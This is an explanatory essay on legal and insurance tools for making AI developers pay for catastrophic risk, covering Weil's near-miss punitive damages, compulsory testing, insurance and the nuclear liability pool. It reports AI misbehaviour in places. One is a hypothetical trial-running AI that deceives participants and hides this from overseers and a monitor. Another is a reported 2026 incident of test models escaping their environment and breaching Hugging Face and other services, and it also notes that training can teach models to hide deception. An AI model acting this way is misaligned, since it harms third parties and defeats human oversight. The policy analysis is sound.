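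This is good evidence that companies notice who will pay when a subsidiary can't. The effect is modest, but it was measured on routine pollution, which a solvent subsidiary still pays for. Akey and Appel also describe three large companies, Lyondell Chemical, Asarco and Chemtura, that filed for bankruptcy after facing cleanup claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion each. The government recovered a fraction of what it had claimed.

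### When a company has little left to lose

A company that is already failing has the weakest incentive to take care. Suppose a start-up has $2 billion in assets and owes its lenders $3 billion. If it carries on carefully, it will go bankrupt and its owners will get nothing. If it rushes out a release, it has a 20% chance of earning $4 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The owners would then have a 20% chance of keeping $3 billion after repaying the lenders. The release is a bad bet for society, because it would earn $800 million on average and cause $1 billion in expected harm. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Larger damages would hardly deter the owners, because they have already lost almost everything a court could take.

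Akey and Appel found that the parent companies behind the increase in pollution were mainly those close to financial distress or already facing environmental claims. These companies may have cut spending on pollution control to free up cash. Akey and Appel acknowledge that studies conflict on whether distressed companies take more risks.

Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, helps explain why results might differ. If a company's owners mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit, they may take more care than would be best for society, to protect their future profits. But if they mainly fear running out of money, they take less care than limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks this second case fits many AI start-ups, because they are spending investors' money quickly and are more likely to fail by falling behind a rival than by causing a catastrophe.

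### Could owners and executives pay instead?

If a company can't pay for the harm it causes, the law could also hold the people who own or run it liable. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that those people have their own assets at stake and can control what the company does.

A parent company usually meets both conditions. Limited liability lets ordinary investors buy small stakes in many companies without monitoring each one, but a parent can already monitor its subsidiary. Reversing the *Bestfoods* approach for AI would stop a large technology company from avoiding liability through a thinly funded subsidiary. It would not help with an independent developer, which has no parent.

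For independent developers, a legislature could make shareholders pay. American banking offers a precedent. Before the 1930s, shareholders of many banks had "double liability" and could owe a further sum, on top of their lost investment, if the bank failed. A similar law could make AI shareholders liable for an extra amount equal to the value of their shares a month before a disaster. If the developer had been worth $500 billion, victims could claim up to another $500 billion from shareholders' other assets, which would not have collapsed with the company. But someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund can't control a developer, and collecting from millions of shareholders in many countries would be slow and expensive. Investors might also lend to developers instead of buying shares. The rule makes most sense for the largest backers, which have both money and influence.

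No executive could pay for a $100 billion disaster either, but personal liability could still change an executive's decision. If the head of the company has a fortune of $50 million, halving a 1% risk of losing it is worth $250,000 to them. The company would pay the $200 million for the precaution, so they would favour it unless it cut their own pay by more than $250,000. Executives' pay does seem to matter, since Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose managers stood to gain more when the share price became more volatile.

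The same imbalance could make executives too cautious, since they would risk everything they own for a small share of the benefits of a release. The law would also have to stop companies from covering their executives' damages and keep executives liable after they change jobs or retire, because a rare disaster will probably happen after they leave. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, especially prison, for people who own too little to be deterred by damages, though he notes that such penalties are costly to impose. Neither damages nor prison would do much to deter a leader who sincerely believes that the model is safe, or that humanity's future depends on their company winning the race.

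### Would compulsory testing help?

A government could keep the limit on liability and change what the developer knows before it releases a model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that can release an algorithm to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. Nobody knows how much the algorithm will harm the public until people use it. If the developer had to pay for all of the harm, it would make the choices that were best for society. The paper then limits the developer's payments to its revenue.

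Suppose that releasing an algorithm would bring in $600 million, that the developer's liability is limited to that revenue, and that the algorithm is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $2 billion in harm. Without a test, the developer would pay $300 million on average and keep $300 million, so it releases the algorithm, at an expected loss to society of $400 million. If a test shows that the algorithm is harmful, the developer has no reason to release it, because it would lose all the revenue. If the test shows that the algorithm is harmless, the developer releases it and everyone gains. In this model, limited liability distorts the developer's choices only while the developer is uncertain about the harm, so combining it with a requirement to test comes close to the best result. The main drawback is that testing delays some algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

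In a later version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers may be more optimistic about the risks than the public is, and that a regulator can't observe what developers believe. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so charging it after the harm works badly even if it can pay. They now recommend compulsory testing, after which a regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. Limits on what the developer can pay make charges after the harm fail at both stages, but testing and approval still work. They compare such a test to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model before making it more widely available. Chen and coauthors also conclude that liability can't fully correct incentives for research into reducing extreme risks, and that regulation can do better.

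These results depend on a test that reveals the danger. A trial with a few thousand users could show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it could easily miss a flaw that leads to disaster only in rare circumstances. A trial is also useful only if the developer can withdraw the model afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when nobody can reverse a release, the best policy is either to allow it or to forbid it. The regulator must make that choice based on what it already believes about the risk.

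## Can courts charge for a catastrophe that nearly happened?

A company may be able to pay for having risked a disaster even if the disaster itself would cost more than the company owns. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts collect this payment when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. The victims would sue and receive compensation as usual, and the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe the company had risked. Weil presented the idea again in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School.

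### The clinical trial

Weil gives the example of a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part. It hides this from the people responsible for the trial and from a simpler AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

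The jury then considers what else might have happened. Suppose it finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Because the punitive damages are meant to deter the company, Weil suggests that part of the money could go to an AI safety fund instead of the participants.

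Weil argues that a company whose AI system botched a drug trial may also have risked a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The company must have believed the system would do what the company wanted, or it wouldn't have deployed it, and that belief was wrong. The company also couldn't have been confident that the system would go wrong in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

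The same method could change the mind of the developer with $20 billion in assets that refused to spend $200 million to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Its victims could collect only $20 billion, which would leave $80 billion unpaid. Suppose a near miss was certain to come first, and the court charged the developer for risking the unpaid part:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
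|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damages for the disaster itself | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Punitive damages after the near miss | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

The precaution would now save the developer as much as it saves society, so the developer would buy it.

This works only if the company can pay the punitive damages. Weil also discusses a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $80 billion, four times what this developer owns. If the risk were one in 10,000, the award would be $8 trillion, and no company could pay it.

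### Which accidents should count?

Many of the harms an AI system can cause are unrelated to catastrophe. Suppose the system in the clinical trial also miscalculated doses, causing another $10 million of harm to different patients. If the company owed punitive damages for those mistakes too, it would spend more on checking the arithmetic, but the system would be just as deceptive. Weil therefore makes punitive damages depend on whether precautions against the smaller harm would also make the catastrophe less likely.

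Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of the catastrophe, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harm.

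If the elasticity is 1 for the deceived participants and 0 for the patients who received the wrong dose, the average is 0.5. The deceived participants suffered half the harm, so as a group they receive $2 billion × ½ × 2, or the full $2 billion. The other patients receive only compensation. Fixing the arithmetic would save the company $10 million in compensatory damages but wouldn't reduce its punitive damages.

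### What American courts would allow

Under existing law, the deceived participants would probably get no punitive damages. Courts require malice or recklessness, and a company that had good reason to think its system was safe would have shown neither. Weil argues that this requirement makes little economic sense, because compensation alone can deter too little even when nobody was reckless. The economists Polinsky and Shavell had already argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability. If only one victim in ten sues, under their rule that victim would collect damages of ten times the harm.

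Courts didn't adopt their idea, and Weil said in an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), that nobody should expect them to adopt his. Many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, and such disapproval seems out of place when a company was only slightly careless. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and that courts have no way to relax the recklessness requirement for AI alone.

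The size of the award is a second obstacle. Each participant would receive 200 times their loss in punitive damages, far above the single-digit ratios that *State Farm* normally allows. At nine to one, the participants would collect $90 million between them, less than 5% of the $2 billion. *State Farm* does let courts consider potential harm as well as actual harm, which helps Weil, but it refers to potential harm to the plaintiff. Most victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would not have been among the participants. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit.

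Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement for AI, and a statute that warned companies might meet the Supreme Court's concern that defendants should know what penalties they face. But a warning might not satisfy the rule about people outside the lawsuit. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, since most of their tort reforms limit liability. He hopes that if politicians become worried enough to consider banning powerful models, making developers pay for the risks they create will look moderate.

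### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The $2 billion award depends entirely on the jury's figure of 0.2%. At 0.02% the company would owe $200 million, and at 2% it would owe $20 billion.

Weil suggests that specialists list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would have done it if it could. For example, if there was a 10% chance that a system could disable a national power grid, and a 1% chance that it would do so if able, the chance of disaster was 0.1%. If that disaster would cost $1 trillion, it adds $1 billion to the award. Weil regards the total as a minimum because no list would be complete, though it could still be too high if the tests exaggerated the dangers.

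The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that increases the award with the number of warning signs in an accident, which would leave less to the jury's discretion. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula, which a legislature could write into law.

Critics may doubt that jurors could estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury has seen how the system failed, but this is less of an advantage than it first appears, because Weil wants the jury to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or deploying the system. The jury can use the accident to decide which dangers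 to examine, and the accident may show what the company should have known, but the jury can't raise its estimate just because the system failed.

Weil also argues that juries don't need to be accurate in every case. Companies respond to what they expect to pay, so awards that are too high will balance those that are too low unless juries lean consistently one way. Such a bias would be hard to detect, because nobody can check juries' estimates against a record of past catastrophes. The errors also balance only if companies can pay the awards that are too high.

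### Removing the warning and leaving the danger

A developer could avoid punitive damages by making a catastrophe less likely, or by preventing the smaller accidents that would lead to a lawsuit. For example, the company in the clinical trial might have two options. It could spend $500 million to halve the risk of catastrophe, which would save it $1 billion in punitive damages. Or it could spend $50 million to train the system never to cause small harms, and leave the 0.2% risk of catastrophe unchanged. The second option would save the full $2 billion at a tenth of the cost.

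Weil told Filan that this possibility worries him. He compares it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to score well on it. His main safeguard is the elasticity in the formula, which gives companies no extra reason to prevent accidents unrelated to the catastrophic risk.

This safeguard does little about the accidents that do reveal the risk, because a court applies the formula only after somebody sues. Weil explains that a measure that reduces small harms but not the catastrophic risk leaves the punitive damages unchanged, unless it eliminates the small harms altogether. A company might unintentionally come close to doing that if it punished a system for every deception it detected and so taught the system to deceive only when nobody would notice.

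### When no warning comes

Some systems might cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first. If the system in the clinical trial had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that revealed the danger and that the company could pay for, the company would expect to pay 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion. To make the company expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion whenever such an accident happened. With a 1% chance, it would have to award $200 billion, which few companies could pay.

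Weil's formula seems to require these larger awards, because it divides by the payable harm the company should have expected. But his worked example divides by the harm the participants actually suffered, which keeps the total at $2 billion. That total is right only if the accident was almost certain to happen.

Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even a dangerous system might have narrow goals, like the one in the clinical trial, or might try to seize power and fail. He added that companies don't need to see many such accidents, or even one, as long as they think one is likely. He sees no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare. But he accepts that some catastrophes may have no smaller version, and that governments would need other policies to prevent those.

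### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI said the models had been looking for the solutions to the test. The law professor Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the reported loss of data "fairly benign", but noted that the models had also breached several other services and that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The incident is what Weil means by a near miss, because the losses were small but the behaviour was alarming.

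Hugging Face did not sue, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In August, Delangue said he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

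On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its documents and to stop similar tests until it could show it could control them. They argued that earlier incidents had put the company on notice of the risks. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced an investigation under consumer-protection law. The state's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands, among other things, documents showing "all damage, harm, and loss" from the incident.

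The first lawsuit followed on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a new state law that prevents developers from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants the court to prevent a repeat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

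California itself sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of endangering the public and making deceptive promises about safety, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give the state full details. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab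 has identified.

### What would Weil's proposal have changed?

Hugging Face would have had a much stronger reason to sue. The $100 million Delangue requested happens to equal the punitive damages for a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. At the 0.2% in Weil's example, the award would be $2 billion, which Hugging Face might have to share with the other services the models reached. Even so, a victim may prefer to stay on good terms with a powerful company, and Delangue had praised OpenAI's help in investigating the breach. LASST and California couldn't collect the damages instead, because a plaintiff with no loss of its own gets nothing under the formula.

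Hugging Face would have to win an ordinary claim before it could collect punitive damages. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI developers if they see the technology as useful. Porcaro would like courts to class advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but he acknowledges that the category has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data. Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence. That might be easier than in the clinical trial, because security researchers have blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate the test environment properly.

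Recklessness might also be easier to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew before the breach that its agents were out of control. If that is true, a jury could award punitive damages under existing law. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how a California jury did so against Meta after seeing evidence of what the company knew and of its deliberate design choices, although that jury was responding to harm that had already happened.

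The limit on ratios would still keep the award small. If Hugging Face had lost $1 million, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $9 million in punitive damages. *State Farm* allows a higher ratio when especially bad conduct causes only a small economic loss, but a $100 million award would require a ratio of 100 to 1.

At trial, OpenAI's experts could say that the models wanted only the answers to a test. Weil argues that this kind of defence should help a company only if it can show that it was confident beforehand that its models' goals were narrow. Hugging Face's experts would ask what the same models might have done if they had pursued a different goal. The jury would have little basis for choosing between a risk of one in 10,000 and a risk of one in ten million, although the first implies an award of $100 million and the second an award of $100,000.

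It is also unclear how the elasticity would apply. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, and it would also make a catastrophe less likely if the main danger is that a model escapes during a test. If the main danger is instead the models' willingness to break into other companies' systems to achieve a goal, isolation would prevent the accident that revealed the problem, but the problem would remain when OpenAI released the models.

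Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models breached other companies' systems, and the number of incidents supports Weil's view that warnings may be common. But when a developer loses control of a model inside its own laboratory, there may be nobody with a loss to sue over, in which case courts can't use Weil's method to charge for the danger. An attorney general can investigate such an incident even if nobody lost any money. California's lawsuit could also force OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, but the profits the state wants it to give up are unrelated to the size of the catastrophe it may have risked.

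## Can compulsory insurance or a bond fill the gap?

Weil's punitive damages depend on a warning accident and on a victim who sues over it. A government can avoid relying on either by requiring financial assurance, which means a company must prove, before it starts a risky activity, that money will be available to pay for any harm. The company may buy insurance, post a bond (a deposit or guarantee that it forfeits if it fails to pay what it owes), or show that it has enough assets of its own.

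Insurance turns a loss that may never happen into a regular bill. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, that person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, they must pay a $5,000 premium whether or not they cause harm.

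The same law could change the mind of the developer that can spend $200 million to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Suppose that the risk and the cost of the precaution both recur every year. Full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. What the precaution saves the developer depends on whether the insurer can check that it is in place:

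| | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Saves $100 million, doesn't buy it | Saves $250 million, buys it |
| Full cover, insurer can check | Saves $500 million, buys it | Saves $500 million, buys it |
| Full cover, insurer can't check | Saves nothing, doesn't buy it | Saves nothing, doesn't buy it |

The last row shows moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. An insurer that can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution must charge the same price either way. The developer with $50 billion would have bought the precaution without insurance, so compulsory cover makes that developer less careful.

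Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring insurance, because their own money then stays at risk. But this shuts out poorer companies whose work would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance still does some good when insurers can't check precautions. For example, a $1 billion premium would stop a release expected to earn only $600 million.

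An insurer can make a company more careful only if it can price the risk, monitor the company and refuse cover if the company won't cooperate. The company must also be liable for the harm, or it has no loss to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point about liability in objecting to a draft Californian report on frontier models, which suggested that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

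### Oil wells in Texas

The oil industry has tried both insurance and bonds. A small drilling company can pollute the groundwater, go bankrupt and leave others to pay for the damage. In 2001, Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance against damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, so a careful driller could expect to pay less.

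*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's records to compare how small and large drillers responded. Large companies could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the law changed much less for them. Small companies' environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some high-cost drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped altogether.

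This is good evidence that compulsory cover can make a dangerous industry safer. Part of the improvement may have come from moving work away from companies that couldn't pay, which doesn't require insurers to know much about drilling. But insurers in Texas had many wells and a long record of accidents to use in setting premiums. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and none of them has yet caused a catastrophe.

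Bonds have often been too small. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought $281 million in bonds to cover environmental liabilities that they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion. Cleaning up their wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, according to data from the research group CarbonTracker, and the bonds would then cover less than 3% of the cost. Every well needs plugging eventually, and the cost is fairly predictable. A regulator would find it much harder to set the right bond amount for a disaster that has never happened.

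### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout argues that insurers can improve companies' choices only if something has already distorted those choices. The distortion can come from limited assets, overconfidence, a race against rivals, or safety research that mostly benefits competitors. Where companies already take about the right amount of care, insurance adds moral hazard without correcting any distortion.

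Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. A company that sells a faulty product risks losing its buyers, but the victims of a model that escapes from a laboratory and commits cybercrimes may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout notes that the evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for catastrophic spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased it.

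Whether insurers take the opportunity depends partly on how the market works. Expensive inspections are worthwhile for one very large policy but not for thousands of small ones. Competition can discourage insurers from investing in a client's safety, because a rival can offer a lower price once the client is safer. Trout thinks mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Their members benefit from each other's safety and can pressure those who are careless.

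Trout therefore proposes a law that would cover only a few frontier developers and specified catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological and nuclear harms. Developers couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it wouldn't be independent enough to restrain the parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers, and would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers failed to agree.

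He thinks a broader law requiring perhaps $100 million of cover from many AI companies would work less well, because insurers would compete for customers, spend little on studying the risk and wait for claims before working out the right price. In an abstract posted by Robinette, the law professor Mark Geistfeld gives another reason for caution about wide liability. Many injured people already have health insurance, so making companies insure the same injuries means the public pays for cover twice.

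In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses that he works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). He completed the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. Under his plan, a mutual insurer or a pool would cover the largest risks, but AIUC could still gain from a law that made AI insurance more common.

Two billion dollars of cover would do little to change the calculation for the developer with $20 billion. Victims could collect $22 billion instead of $20 billion, so the precaution would save the developer $110 million a year instead of $100 million, which is still less than its $200 million cost. The insurer could require the precaution as a condition of cover, but would save only $10 million a year in expected claims. If the insurer were a mutual, its members would have little reason to impose that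 expense on themselves for so small a saving.

Trout answers that measures against smaller catastrophes should also help prevent larger ones, and that beyond some level of damage, the amount at stake probably has little effect on safety efforts. This seems plausible for better isolation of a test environment, which would stop both minor and major escapes, but less plausible for an expensive safeguard that is useful only in the worst case.

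### What cyber insurance achieved

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market for insurance against hacking. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards worked and reward customers who adopted them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, much faster than a regulator could rewrite its rules. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, report that the market grew but did little to improve security.

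Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would have cost more and might have driven the customer to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so improving security barely changed what a customer paid.

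Past claims were also a poor guide to future losses, because hackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. They add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case breach victims used the information in court. An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to sue, and the second may be cheaper.

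Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI. Developers have little reason to publicise their failures, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a fault in one popular model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests without waiting for insurers to produce the evidence.

Trout accepts many of these problems but is more hopeful. Cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic safeguards to require. AI insurers could attack a model themselves to look for weaknesses, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. He favours disclosure laws and strict liability for catastrophes to reduce the rewards for hiding evidence.

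Trout also argues that crude prices can be useful. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses were only about 32% of their premiums, so they had charged enough overall. If an AI insurer charged a developer more for deploying its models more widely, the developer would have a reason to limit deployment. But this doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's main objection. Such a premium might stop a reckless release, but it would give the developer no reason to buy the $200 million precaution for a release that went ahead. The cyber insurers were also profitable partly because their policies excluded or limited the worst losses.

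### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which private insurers wouldn't provide on their own. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees victims compensation up to a limit and protects the industry from claims above it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers:

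| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Harm above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No fixed amount |

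Owners pay into the pool only after an accident. They cannot be required to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait more than six years for all of the money. In return for the cap, the owners take on all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

No American accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers had money ready for families as soon as Pennsylvania's governor advised some of them to leave. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability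 for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Trout reports that critical safety incidents at the plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers part of the credit. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each site and charges more for sites that score badly. Its scores correlate with government inspectors' findings.

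He is also impressed by their early estimates. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident records showed that the insurers were much closer. This is encouraging for AI, because the insurers had very little data. But they were estimating how often a core would be damaged, not how much the worst possible release would cost, and the law capped their losses. Insurers did far worse with a danger they had overlooked. Before September 11, 2001, they commonly covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

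Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because plant owners don't pay for cover against the worst accidents. The pool also weakens the incentive to be careful, because an owner whose reactor caused a $90 billion disaster would pay it the same amount per reactor as every other owner, at most about $166 million. Losing the plant would probably hurt the owner more. The pool gives owners a reason to watch each other, since each would have to help pay for another's accident. But government regulators were licensing and inspecting the same plants, so we can't tell from the safety record alone how much difference the insurers made.

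Weil's argument about uninsurable harm also counts against a scheme that caps AI developers' liability. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he writes that a disaster could bankrupt the developer and exhaust "any plausible insurance policy", so even an insured developer could be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes. A cap would also leave harm above the limit uncompensated, even if the developer could afford to pay for it.

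### What insurers cover in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks far smaller than these. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers have only reserved the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

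Older policies may still cover AI without mentioning it, especially if a defect injures someone or damages property. A few insurers also sell policies written for AI. Munich Re pays when a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for losses from errors such as false statements by a chatbot. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and requires customers to pass an independent safety assessment that includes quarterly tests.

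Frontier developers can buy more cover than that, but far too little for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

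Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, suggests that insurers' retreat from AI could improve safety, because companies that want cover will need better standards. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is less optimistic, because an insurer that excludes AI completely has no reason to tell customers how to use it safely. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers can see what they are covering. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insurers' retreat are exaggerated and expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for hacking.

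### Who could cover $100 billion?

To cover a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, an insurer would have to charge more than the expected loss of $1 billion a year. With only a handful of developers to insure, it couldn't count on steady premiums to pay for an occasional claim, so it would need close to the full $100 billion available from the start. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would rise to $6 billion.

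Actual prices could be higher. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates, $100 billion of cover would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year, or six to ten times the expected harm. A developer that had to pay that much might cancel releases that would do more good than harm.

The $100 billion of cover would also be five times the roughly $20 billion that commercial insurers could provide. Trout reports that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, and that money already backs their policies on homes, cars and businesses. Covering five developers for $100 billion each would put almost half of it at risk.

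A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could collect the money after a disaster, as the nuclear industry's pool does. But 95 reactors share that pool, and if only five developers shared a $100 billion loss, each would owe $20 billion. That would take everything from a developer with $20 billion in assets, and a disaster that turned the public against AI could reduce the value of all five at once. A $100 billion bond would avoid moral hazard by putting the developer's own money at stake, but only the very richest companies could post one.

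CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a scheme in which private insurance pays first, an industry pool pays next and the government covers what remains. An industry report it cites proposes about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. CSIS warns that the scheme would need a different design from the one for nuclear power, because a fault in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, while a reactor accident happens in one place.

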